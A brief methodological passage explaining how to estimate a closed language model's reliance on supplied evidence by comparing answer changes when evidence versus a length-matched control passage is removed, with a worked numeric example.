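If a closed model doesn't provide probabilities, a researcher can count changed answers instead. Suppose removing the evidence changes a model's answer on 60 of 500 questions, and removing a control passage of the same length changes it on 15. The difference is 45 questions, or 9 percentage points. The same calculation works for Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-4B. It measures how much each model's answers depend on the evidence, but not whether the evidence reached the selected option directly, through the question, or by some other route.
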